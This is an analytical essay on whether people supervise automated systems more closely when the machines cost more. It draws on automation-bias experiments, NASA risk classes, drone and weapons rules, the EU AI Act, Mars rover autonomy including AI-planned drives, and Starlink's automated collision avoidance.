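Sato and colleagues based their experiment on one by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), in which people with a more demanding steering task trusted the alarm less and also paid less attention to the gauges it monitored. Their distrust didn't lead to closer supervision, because they had less attention to spare. Sato and colleagues saw a smaller sign that harder steering drew attention away from the gauges. When people were looking at the gauges, the probability that their eyes moved back to the steering display was 46% if the steering was difficult and 41% if it was easy.

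Evidence that workload increases trust itself is less consistent. People building pyramids with a robot trusted it more when the task was mentally demanding, but in the convoy experiment with 126 people, trust in the automation fell as workload rose. The experiment by Sato and colleagues is a weak test because participants rated the two versions of the task almost equally demanding (51.7 and 49.8 on a scale that runs to 126).

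Someone who barely checks each of many cheap agents may simply be too busy to look.

### Having to answer for mistakes

Accountability experiments usually measure two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow the automation without checking other evidence, or even though that evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both among 80 students on simulated flights. Half the students had an automated aid that pointed out events and recommended responses.

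The aid failed to flag six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong. The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it flagged 81% of events when it actually flagged 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, so relying on it was often sensible.

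*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested whether accountability would reduce automation bias errors in a simulated cockpit. People who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to make these errors.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots who were used to computerised cockpits, varied what they had to answer for, and found no significant effect on performance. Differences appeared only in a later analysis that singled out pilots who said they felt accountable. The researchers couldn't assign that feeling at random, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to have it. Professional pilots may also feel so responsible already that an experimenter can add little. Someone running a 58-cent agent might respond more to being held accountable, but these experiments don't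 test that.

An organisation that names a person as responsible for an agent therefore can't assume that the person will check the agent more. The appointment determines who takes the blame, but any effect on supervision may depend on whether the person feels responsible.

León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, studied 40 people who worked with an AI system on more equal terms and found that accountability led them to share more resources with it. Sharing resources with a system differs from checking its work, so the result is only weak evidence about supervision.

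### Nobody varied the price of the machine

None of these experiments varied the price of the machine. Participants risked a virtual fall, their own time or their own money, or they read about danger to a convoy or a company. Shaw's experiment comes closest because it put a dollar figure on failure, but the participant bore the extra $30, and the amount was unrelated to the price of a drone. The experiment is better evidence of the effect of accountability, because people intervened more when they bore more of the loss.

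Researchers could easily test the effect of price directly by telling half the players of Shaw's game that each drone costs $5,000 and the other half that it costs $5 million, while keeping the points, the pay and the danger to others the same. If players watched the expensive drones more closely, price would matter in its own right. If they did so only when a lost drone's cost came out of their pay, accountability would be the better explanation.

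Even that experiment would show cause and effect only for one person doing one task. A participant can look more carefully or intervene, but the owner of a real system also decides how many supervisors to hire, what the system may access and whether to insure it. An owner might respond to higher stakes by paying for more testing, which wouldn't appear in a count of interventions.

Laboratory effects could be larger or smaller than those at work. Losing $40 is trivial compared with losing a job, so real stakes might change behaviour more. But people also get used to danger. In the virtual heights experiment, the 70-metre drop felt less risky by the end of 16 repairs at that height, and a supervisor may do the same job for years, with far more time to get used to its risks.

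The experiments also provide little evidence about AI agents, because the automation in them mostly raised alarms, gave advice or followed fixed rules in a game. Fike, Wang and Bashir point out in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that researchers have paid more attention to what makes people trust AI than to how their reliance on it changes. A trial of approval prompts with 1,053 testers involved decisions closer to those that users of agents make every day.

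## What written rules tie oversight to

Organisations write rules in advance for which systems get more scrutiny. Each rule has a trigger, such as a price, a weight or the number of people under a flight path. The triggers show what the rule-writers thought should set the level of oversight. They are weaker evidence of what happens in practice, because operators can ignore a rule, and the rule-writers may have chosen a trigger because it was easy to measure.

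### NASA's four risk classes

NASA's current rule for grading robotic missions from A (least risk accepted) to D, NPR 8705.4B, has been in force since 1 November 2024. In it, NASA (2024) lists four considerations for choosing a class:

| Consideration | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Very high | High | Medium | Low |
| Length of the main mission | Over 5 years | 3 to 5 years | 1 to 3 years | Under 1 year |
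| Complexity | Very high | High | Medium | Medium to low |
| Life-cycle cost | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to low |

NASA puts no dollar figures on "high" or "medium" cost. Life-cycle cost covers development, launch and operations to the end of the main mission, so it is broader than replacement cost. No single consideration decides the class. NASA says a ten-year mission could be class C and a two-month mission could be class A, if the other considerations supported it. The head of the NASA division that sponsors the mission chooses the class and has to record the reasons.

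Price therefore counts, but only alongside the mission's importance, length and difficulty, which tend to rise with it.

A stricter risk class can also raise a mission's cost. Leitner (2023), a chief engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, explains in the slides *Risk classification modernization* that a class A mission accepts a large risk of overruns to bring the risk of technical failure close to zero. Inspections and tests cost money, so some class A missions are expensive partly because they are class A. Leitner describes the class as a level of risk tolerance set "with some independence from the cost", and says NASA accounts for cost through separate project categories. Those categories affect at least one kind of scrutiny, because independent specialists check the flight software of class A and B projects in categories 1 and 2.

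The class mostly determines how carefully engineers design, build and test the spacecraft. It sets the expected grade of electronic parts and how widely inspectors apply quality controls. A class A spacecraft should tolerate faults that would end the mission, injure someone or damage other people's property. For class D, where NASA accepts more risk, it expects this only for faults that could injure someone or damage other people's property.

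Some requirements are the same in every class. They cover safety at the launch site, nuclear material, orbital debris and planetary protection (keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and anything harmful from those worlds off Earth). A project that wants an exemption has to request one formally, however cheap its spacecraft is.

Goddard takes this furthest with payloads below class D. *Risk Classification and Risk based Safety and Mission Assurance* (Leitner, 2014) describes "Do No Harm" projects, which only have to avoid harming people or other property, such as the space station that carries them. NASA doesn't record a mishap if such a payload never works, but it does if a class D science mission fails early.

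### Testing the spacecraft, not watching it

These classes concern design assurance rather than operational supervision. NPR 8705.4B doesn't set a number of flight controllers or limit a spacecraft's autonomy, so a class A probe could run unsupervised for months without breaking any of these rules.

A mission's class affects live monitoring during critical events, such as separation from the rocket or a landing. NASA expects class A and B missions to send spacecraft readings to the ground, where someone monitors them. Class C and D missions need only record the readings for a later investigation. Live monitoring is partly meant to give people time to spot a problem and send commands to fix it, which may not be possible on a class D mission. But these events take up a tiny part of most missions.

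NASA also supervises the people who build its spacecraft, and how it does so depends heavily on the class. Leitner and Hyde's *Modernizing NASA's Risk Classification System* describes two approaches. In classes A and B, NASA generally has approval rights over most major decisions, and work regularly stops while the builder waits for an answer. In classes C and D, NASA has access to information and joins discussions but doesn't approve decisions. When a review board decides what to do about a failure or a defective part, NASA staff vote on everything in class A and on major matters in class B. In the lower classes they take part, but their vote isn't required.

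This is close to the difference between an AI agent that needs approval for each action and one whose user can only read the logs. NASA gives the engineers who build lower-class missions more autonomy, but only in their work on the ground, before the spacecraft has to make any decisions.

### Whether the extra scrutiny works

Leitner and Hyde list 48 missions launched since 2000 that Goddard managed or contributed to, and find that a mission's class doesn't predict how long the mission lasts. RHESSI, a class D solar observatory, had a planned life of two years and lasted 16. GOES-L, a class A weather satellite, lasted the ten years its planners expected. Swift, a class C telescope, had a planned life of two years and was still working after 17, although it used ordinary commercial parts for about 40% of its components.

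Leitner and Hyde conclude that there is no evidence that the stricter practices make missions more reliable. Some may do harm. Screening electronic parts, for example, stresses them and takes time that engineers could have spent testing the whole spacecraft. They say people favor strict practices partly out of a habit of seeing less risk wherever NASA has more control.

We can't tell from the table whether the extra scrutiny works, because NASA puts its most complex missions in class A. Those missions would probably fail more often if engineers treated them like class D missions. If the extra scrutiny exactly offset the extra difficulty, every class would do equally well, and the table would look much as it does now.

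The sample is also small, with only four class A missions and five class D missions. Of the 48 spacecraft, 36 were still operating in July 2022, so their final lifetimes were unknown. Other missions ended because they had finished their work or become outdated. The two missions with a lifetime of zero, one after a launch failure and one after a failure of attitude control, were both class C. Even if class made no difference, there would be a 22% chance that both losses fell outside classes A and B. Leitner and Hyde also cite a broader study by the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, in which class D and technology-demonstration spacecraft tended to succeed less often.

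### Budgets, Congress and fleets

The GOES-R weather satellites were expensive, but NASA could replace them, with few restrictions on when it could launch, and they were joining a fleet that already worked well. They started in class A, but NOAA, the weather agency paying for them, moved them to class B shortly after an early design review to contain the cost. The satellites themselves stayed much the same. According to Leitner and Hyde, the project also kept most of its class A practices, so the change was mostly symbolic.

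An expensive satellite is worth protecting, but its price also gives its funder more reason to worry about overruns. A high price can therefore lead to more scrutiny, or to a lower class chosen to save money. GOES-R had more scrutiny than typical class B missions, which shows how little a class can reveal about the work engineers actually do.

Leitner and Hyde write that a mission's visibility to Congress and to the scientists or others who use its data drives the tolerance for risk. A failure that legislators notice can hurt an agency well beyond the value of the spacecraft. In the formula for supervision, this means giving mission loss a weight above 1. Leitner and Hyde base their claim on their judgement as experienced NASA engineers, not on measurement. Testing it would require missions of similar cost and scientific value that received different amounts of attention from Congress.

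Goddard also has a method for counting a group of lower-class spacecraft as a higher-class mission. The method assigns a proven class C spacecraft a reliability of 0.8. A mission that launches five of them and needs only three to work has a 0.94 chance of success, which is enough for class B. Four class D spacecraft, rated at 0.66 each, reach 0.88 if the mission needs two, which is enough for class C. Owners of cheap systems can therefore buy extra copies instead of paying for closer scrutiny of each one.

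The calculation assumes the copies fail independently. Leitner and Hyde warn against using the figures to predict reliability, because the method can't account for an unexpected solar storm or an undetected manufacturing fault. In an example from Leitner's slides, a single manufacturing flaw in one type of ceramic capacitor damaged or destroyed at least six spacecraft.

### Drones and the people underneath them

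NASA owns the spacecraft it classifies. Aviation regulators don't own the drones they regulate, and their rules depend mainly on who could get hurt.

In Europe, low-risk drone flights need no prior authorisation if they stay within the limits of the "open" category. Weight largely determines how close a drone may fly to people. A drone under 250 grams may fly over uninvolved people, though not over crowds, while the heaviest allowed, just under 25 kilograms, must stay well away from people and built-up areas. The pilot must normally keep the drone in sight, whatever its weight. Heavier drones usually cost more, but the limits are based on the damage a falling drone can do, so a more expensive camera doesn't change them unless it adds weight.

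Riskier drone flights need an authorisation, usually based on the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 of SORA in September 2025. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The target was chosen so that drones pose no more danger than crewed aircraft to people not involved in the flight. Mid-air collisions have separate targets.

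The operator first finds a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. These are some of the values:

| Drone (maximum size and speed) | Closed ground, no outsiders | Fewer than 50 people per km² | Dense city, up to 50,000 people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre, 25 metres per second | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 metres, 75 metres per second | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 20 metres, 120 metres per second | 3 | 6 | 9 |

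SORA's ground risk calculation counts only deaths of people outside the operation, so the aircraft's price plays no part in it. A one-metre drone over a dense city gets the same risk class as a 20-metre aircraft over farmland, though the larger one probably costs many times as much. If the ground below is closed off, the larger aircraft drops to class 3. SORA also leaves out liability and insurance, and EASA notes that national authorities may consider financial loss separately.

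The operator can then lower the class. Observing the flight from the ground, a form of operational supervision, takes off one point. A device that softens the impact, such as a parachute, can take off one or two, and so can restrictions on when and where the drone flies. One point usually represents about a tenfold change in risk. EASA will therefore accept a parachute or an emptier route instead of an observer. It also recognises that some highly automated drones may fly with no way for a pilot to intervene.

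The final ground class and the risk of hitting another aircraft together determine how much evidence the operator must provide. At the lower of the six levels, the authorities may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. Level IV requires an EASA report on the design, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, as for a conventional aircraft. Most of the extra scrutiny is again of the design, but here the reason for it is danger to others. For several drones flying together, as in a light show, EASA recommends looking for faults that could bring them all down.

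The US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, regulate supervision more directly. The pilot or an observer has to keep the drone in sight, and one person can't fly two drones at once without a waiver. These limits apply to every drone under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), whether it costs $300 or $30,000. Pilots must also report an accident that causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone, so losing the drone doesn't by itself require a report under this provision.

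In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a set of rules to make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The requirements would depend on the type of work, the weight of the drones, the size of the fleet and how many people live below. A delivery company with the simpler form of approval could have up to 100 active drones, with staff overseeing the operation instead of a pilot for each aircraft. These details may change, as Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review. The objections described in *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) concern safety.

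A limit on fleet size could indirectly affect cheap systems, because a company is more likely to own 1,000 drones if each costs little. A company with that many would need the more demanding approval.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons ties oversight to the use of force, not to the weapons' price, even though the Pentagon owns them. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and how the military uses it, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

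Weapons get extra scrutiny mainly if they can select and engage targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks while an operator supervises them, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. A $1,000 expendable drone that picks human targets by itself would need the same approvals as a $30 million aircraft that does so.

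The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones, so it requires no extra review for an unarmed surveillance aircraft, however expensive. It also excludes autonomous systems for operations in cyberspace, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that attacks computer networks, even if the agent could do more damage than many weapons. Other military rules may still apply to such an agent.

Like NASA's classes, the directive applies mainly before a weapon is used. It requires realistic testing and designs that reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks. Commanders still have to decide how closely to watch a weapon that has passed its reviews.

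### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general rule on supervising AI. It applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure, with some exceptions for minor tasks. They also include AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products.

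Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, reject its output and stop it safely. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

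Price doesn't affect this classification either. A 58-cent agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while an agent that spends $150,000 a month writing a video game would not. But the list of uses is only a rough guide to how much harm an agent can do. It may not cover an ordinary coding agent with permission to delete a company's customer records, even though one error by that agent could do far more harm than a badly ranked application.

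None of these requirements is binding yet. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing last updated in October 2026, an amendment passed this year postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. The first, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a legal critique, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendment "more cosmetic than real", because it mainly delayed the rules.

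When Article 14 does apply, it may be more reliable at ensuring that people can supervise a system than at ensuring that they pay attention. A provider can build a stop button and an employer can assign someone to press it, but that person, like the pilots in the accountability experiments, may not check any more carefully.

### Where dollars do count

The US military classifies accidents partly by what they cost. Under the thresholds it introduced in October 2019, an accident is Class A, the most serious, if it kills someone, causes a permanent total disability or does at least $2.5 million of damage. Class B starts at $600,000, Class C at $60,000 and Class D at $25,000, and injuries can also put an accident in a higher class. These classes are unrelated to NASA's mission classes.

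The accident class helps determine how deeply the military investigates. A Class A accident normally gets a full board of investigators, while a minor one may get a single officer. A $3.5 million drone that crashes in an empty desert is a Class A accident, but if a $1,000 drone crashes beside it, the damage is below even the Class D threshold. Only price separates these two crashes. A crash that kills someone is Class A regardless of the drone's price.

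This is the clearest written rule tying oversight to the value of the machine, though the oversight is a review after the loss. The review helps later flights, and the benefit is larger when each aircraft costs millions. Investigating the loss of a $1,000 drone would probably cost more than the drone. In 2025 the military went further and reclassified small drones as consumables.

Dollar thresholds also become outdated. The military raised the Class A limit from $1 million to $2 million in 2009 and to $2.5 million in 2019, so an accident that once required a full investigation may no longer require one, even with the same damage.

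NASA and the military wrote the rules that take a system's price into account, and they wrote them about their own property. The FAA and EASA, which protect outsiders from other people's machines, leave price out, as does the Pentagon in its rules about whom its weapons might kill. Safety standards for industrial robots and rules for automated trading also focus mainly on harm to others.

| Rule | What triggers more scrutiny | Does the system's price count? |
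|---|---|---|
| NASA's risk classes | Priority, mission length, complexity and life-cycle cost together | Yes, as part of life-cycle cost |
| NASA's safety, debris and planetary-protection rules | Danger to people, other spacecraft or other worlds | No |
| European open category | Weight and distance from people | No |
| SORA | Size, speed, people below and other air traffic | No |
| US Part 107 accident reports | Serious injury, or over $500 of damage to other property | No, the drone's own value is excluded |
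| US Part 108 (proposed) | Type of work, weight, fleet size and people below | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Ability to select and engage targets without further human action | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use in a high-risk area or as a safety component | No |
| US military accident classes | Death, injury or dollar damage | Yes, unless injuries already put the accident in the top class |

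## Observed practice with spacecraft

NASA's risk classes mostly govern work on the ground, so they don't determine how much autonomy a spacecraft has after launch. If price determined it, the most expensive spacecraft would have the least autonomy. Since costly probes also tend to be distant, it is more useful to compare machines at the same distance, such as two Mars rovers, or one probe at different moments in its flight.

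### When commands arrive too late

Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, explain when a spacecraft has to act alone. Most of them worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. Normally a spacecraft sends data to Earth, where people analyse it, make a plan and send back new commands. The spacecraft needs autonomy if conditions change faster than this loop can respond and nobody can predict the changes well enough to plan for them. Signal travel time is only part of the delay, because data rates are also low and a planet's rotation can block contact for long periods. A proposed Mercury lander would be out of contact for six weeks of night.

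In this account, price is not a reason for giving spacecraft autonomy, as NASA's Deep Impact mission illustrates. The mission sent a small impactor to hit the comet Tempel 1 while another craft observed. The comet was about 7 kilometres across, and the impactor approached it at 10 kilometres per second, so it would have travelled 600 kilometres during each minute spent waiting for a command. The comet's exact size, shape and orbit could not be determined from Earth beforehand. The impactor therefore steered itself using navigation software called AutoNav.

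The impactor was expendable, since it couldn't do its job and survive. But the mission had only one, and a miss would have wasted the whole trip. Amini and colleagues write that the mission had to use AutoNav, and that engineers could model and supervise its decisions well enough to trust them. The impactor had so much autonomy because of the communication delay. Because the mission had only one attempt, engineers took great care over software that would run once and then be destroyed.

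The same spacecraft can also need different amounts of autonomy at different times. Radiation near Jupiter can reset a probe's electronics and put it into safe mode, in which it stops its work and waits for instructions. Safe mode may be acceptable on the long cruise to Jupiter, but during a close pass of Europa it could make Europa Clipper miss measurements that are the purpose of the mission. Amini and colleagues suggest software that gets the probe working again without help. The probe costs the same in both phases, and its high value to the mission is a reason to give it more autonomy during the flyby.

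Waiting for people can also delay a mission in its quieter phases. Dawn, a probe with a low-thrust electric engine, lost four days of thrust on its way to the dwarf planet Ceres and reached its first planned orbit 26 days late.

### Proven software that missions leave out

Communication delay doesn't explain why missions turn down autonomy that would be useful but not essential. More than 93% of the time, the Curiosity rover's target-selection software, AEGIS, pointed a laser instrument at the kind of rock scientists wanted, compared with 24% for blind aiming. Yet Amini and colleagues report that missions don't regularly use autonomous functions that have already worked in flight, even those that offer large benefits at little risk. The same is true of flagships, NASA's largest and most expensive missions.

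They mainly blame NASA's culture. Autonomy can reduce risk, but people at NASA still perceive it as a risk, partly because the agency has succeeded for decades without much of it. A 1980 report to NASA by a group led by the astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar complaint, calling the agency's use of computer science "conservative and unimaginative".

Amini and colleagues describe the same caution in "competed" missions, which usually cost less than flagships. Teams propose these missions and NASA picks the winners. Engineers stick to familiar designs in their proposals because anything that looks risky could lose them the competition. So the caution isn't confined to the most expensive spacecraft, and part of it comes from what the proposers themselves could lose. Competed missions are still expensive, though. Maranto (2024), in *LLMSat*, puts the development cost of one, the asteroid probe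 OSIRIS-REx, at $588.5 million. Comparing competed missions with flagships therefore can't show how NASA would treat a $1 million probe.

Risk aversion is one of several barriers to autonomy. A new camera can replace an old one with little effect on the rest of a spacecraft, whereas software that plans and acts for the whole craft affects its design, its testing and its operators' jobs. NASA's divisions also coordinate poorly. These problems would slow the spread of autonomy even at an agency willing to take risks. The white paper was written to argue for more investment in autonomy, and it relies on its authors' experience, not on a count of missions that considered such software and rejected it.

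### Trials on demonstration craft and old ones

If operators are protecting the mission more than the machine, they should be more willing to experiment when little of the mission is at stake, as with a craft built to test technology or one that has finished its main job.

Remote Agent, an early trial of this kind, ran on Deep Space 1, a $152 million probe that Furniss describes as the first of NASA's New Millennium technology demonstrations. NASA launched the probe in October 1998 and ran the trial between 17 and 21 May 1999, while the probe was cruising towards its target. Operators could give Remote Agent goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine 90% of the time, and leave it to work out the individual commands.

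Engineers were careful even on a demonstration spacecraft. In the validation report *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Gamble and colleagues write that the Remote Agent software controlled only some of the spacecraft's systems, including the engine, camera and steering. The faults it had to diagnose were simulated. Operators could also choose how much to delegate, from a traditional list of commands to full planning on board. A couple of bugs appeared in flight, but Remote Agent met all its objectives. Even so, Amini and colleagues cite it as a demonstration that never led to routine use on science missions.

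NASA launched the Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite in 2000 for a one-year mission. By 2004, well after that mission was due to end, it was running software that analysed its images on board, discarded those spoiled by cloud and chose what to photograph next. EO-1 orbited close to Earth, so signal delay can't have been the reason for giving it this autonomy.

The Opportunity rover landed on Mars in January 2004 for a three-month main mission. Its operators began letting the AEGIS software choose some of its science targets in 2010.

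Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, was built as a demonstration. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) explains that this meant engineers could risk using fast commercial chips that nobody had proven in space. They expected Ingenuity to make at most five flights, and it made 72.

| Trial | When | Demonstration craft? | After the main mission? | Could people have done the job from Earth? |
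|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 | May 1999 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Science software on EO-1 | By 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but more slowly |
| AEGIS on Opportunity | From 2010 | No | Yes | Yes, but more slowly |
| Ingenuity's flights | From 2021 | Yes | No | No |

All four cases fit the claim, but Ingenuity is weak evidence for it. A helicopter on Mars has to react far faster than a pilot on Earth could, so its operators had to let it fly itself. In the other three cases, operators could have kept full control but chose to grant some autonomy.

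An ageing system such as the Mars rover Opportunity can help show whether operators limit autonomy because of a system's price or because of its remaining value to the mission. By 2010, Opportunity had long since finished the work NASA sent it to do, but a replacement would have cost no less. Its operators accepted more autonomy, as the mission-value explanation predicts.

The timing has other possible explanations. Engineers often write new software after launch, so it tends to arrive late in a mission whatever the operators' attitude to risk. By then the operators also know the spacecraft better. These trials are also famous successes, so they may not be typical. Amini and colleagues recommend that NASA use every extended mission to demonstrate autonomous functions, which suggests that operators do not already do so routinely.

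### An expensive rover that drives itself

Perseverance is the main counterexample. It cost billions of dollars and has no duplicate on Mars. It is not a technology demonstration, and operators did not wait until late in its life to give it autonomy. By October 2026 it had driven 28.10 miles (45.22 kilometres), farther than any other vehicle on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that the rover's AutoNav system assessed the terrain for more than 90% of that distance. For the older and cheaper rovers Spirit and Opportunity, the share was about 5%.

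All three rovers worked on Mars, so signal delay can't explain the gap. Perseverance's operators were already relying on its software during the main mission. In spring 2022, about a year after landing, the software planned about 95% of a 5-kilometre trek to an ancient river delta.

Better equipment explains much of the difference. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, credit a second onboard computer, whose co-processor speeds up image analysis. Perseverance can analyze images of the ground while driving at close to top speed, which the earlier rovers couldn't do. In this case, a bigger budget may even have increased autonomy by paying for hardware that made self-driving practical.

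The 90% figure overstates how often the rover chooses its own path. Maimone and colleagues break down its driving up to December 2025 by mode:

- For 75% of the distance, the rover mapped the terrain and steered around hazards itself.
- For 23%, it followed the path that people had sent, whatever its image analysis found.
- For less than 1%, it checked for obstacles and would have stopped at one instead of going round it.

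The higher figure probably includes stretches where the rover examined the terrain but still followed the path sent from Earth. The 75% figure is a better measure of how much the rover decides for itself, and it is still far above Opportunity's.

People limit the rover's decisions in advance. They pick the destination, mark zones it must avoid, and set how much its wheels may slip before it stops. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its cameras couldn't track its movement, and the software cut short two drives. For the next drive, planners switched off the usual safeguard and required one successful position measurement every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and according to the design specifications, the rover could free itself even after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The planners gave an irreplaceable machine more freedom because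 they had worked out the worst likely outcome.

Perseverance also gets a lot of human attention, mostly between drives. The team that runs its driving, arm and sampling equipment has had up to 60 engineers. Its longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. So a system can have a lot of autonomy and a lot of supervision at the same time, which a count of self-driven miles doesn't capture.

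Some of that attention is becoming unnecessary. On a long drive, Perseverance's estimate of its position could be wrong by up to 35 metres. If the rover might be too close to dangerous ground, it stopped, and mapping experts on Earth compared its photographs with orbital images to tell it where it was. That could take a day or more. Since February 2026, the rover has been able to make the comparison itself in about two minutes. JPL reports that engineers first tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right location every time.

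Perseverance's location software runs on a commercial processor that the rover originally used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. Because part of the processor's memory is damaged, the rover repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only if the results agree closely. NASA had accepted the risk of using this hardware in a demonstration, and its success persuaded engineers to try it on the rover. JPL writes that, with the location problem solved, operators can send Perseverance potentially unlimited distances without it contacting Earth.

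### The AI-planned drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world, and says the AI created a safe route "without the input of human route planners". People still checked the route closely before the rover moved.

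Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the drive was planned. JPL's engineers gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude studied images from orbit, built a path out of ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands. The engineers then ran the commands through their everyday simulation, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's position and any hazards.

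Finally, the engineers reviewed the plan. Ground-level photographs, which Claude hadn't seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route into shorter segments. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, calls the changes minor. Perseverance also had AutoNav to steer it around obstacles between the points on the route.

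The engineers checked the model's work to protect the rover that would carry out its commands. The model costs almost nothing to run compared with the rover, and Anthropic notes that people use the same model to draft emails, so the price of the AI doesn't explain this much oversight. The engineers may also have been careful because the method was new, in which case the checks could shrink as it builds a track record. Anthropic says the engineers expect the method to halve the time they spend planning routes.

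Claude's plan and AutoNav's decisions put the same rover at risk, but only the plan went to a person for approval. People on Earth could review the plan for as long as they liked. AutoNav makes its decisions on Mars, and the rover would barely move if it had to wait for approval from Earth at each rock. The rover's price was the same in both cases, and human approval stopped where signal delay made it impractical.

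### Starlink's collision avoidance

SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites orbit close enough to Earth that signal delay matters very little. They are cheap for spacecraft, and there are thousands of them. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that the satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid collisions between December 2025 and May 2026. That was up from 148,696 in the previous six months, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, and the total for the year was more than three times the total for 2024.

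Starlink's latest figure works out at one manoeuvre every 76 seconds. People in a normal control room could not deliberate over each one, and Starlink's system is automatic. In general, a satellite moves if the chance of a collision is above 3 in 10 million. People set that threshold and coordinate with other operators, which SpaceX did hundreds of times in the six months. When another company's satellite crosses Starlink's orbits, the two companies usually agree that the other company may move first and that SpaceX can still act closer to the encounter if the danger remains.

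By contrast, a single valuable spacecraft traditionally has its own control room, as Hobbs and colleagues note. Maranto gives OSIRIS-REx's operating cost as $283 million over nine years, or about $31 million a year. The comparison with an internet satellite is rough, because an asteroid mission involves much more planning, but it gives some idea of how much people will spend to run one machine they can't replace.

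### Price or number

Starlink satellites are both cheap and numerous, and either fact could explain why people don't review each manoeuvre. A newer Starlink satellite moves about 46 times a year. If SpaceX owned only one, an employee could spend an hour reviewing each manoeuvre and would need to do so only about once every eight days, however cheap the satellite was. The actual fleet, about 9,800 satellites based on SpaceX's averages, requires more than 1,100 decisions a day. At an hour each and $100 an hour, reviewing them would take about 140 people a day and cost about $42 million a year.

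SpaceX could probably afford to have people review collision warnings, even with so many satellites. The size of the fleet mainly makes automation more economical, because the cost of writing and testing collision-avoidance software is spread over all the satellites. The owner of a single satellite might find it cheaper to pay someone to review the occasional warning. By this reasoning, a company with 9,800 expensive satellites would also automate.

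A satellite's price still affects whether a particular decision is worth a person's time. Suppose the risk of a collision is exactly at SpaceX's threshold and only the satellite itself is at stake. If the satellite is worth $1 million, not maneuvering costs 30 cents on average. If it is worth $1 billion, the average cost is $300, and an hour of an analyst's time might be worth paying for. A spacecraft also doesn't have to be one of many to be given autonomy, since EO-1 was a single satellite.

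SpaceX is also much more cautious about collisions than the price of its satellites would suggest. It says the industry's standard threshold is 1 in 10,000, over 300 times higher than its own. The size of its fleet is a good reason for this caution, because risks small enough to ignore for one satellite add up across many. Suppose every warning carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. An owner who ignored all 46 warnings a year for one satellite could expect a collision about once in 2,200 years. If SpaceX had ignored 207,152 such warnings in six months, it could have expected about two collisions in that time.

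A collision would also create debris that endangers SpaceX's other satellites and those of other companies. Hobbs and colleagues mention that one collision could lead to more. SpaceX may not avoid a collision for long, even with its low threshold. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Space.com that he thinks one involving a working Starlink satellite is coming.

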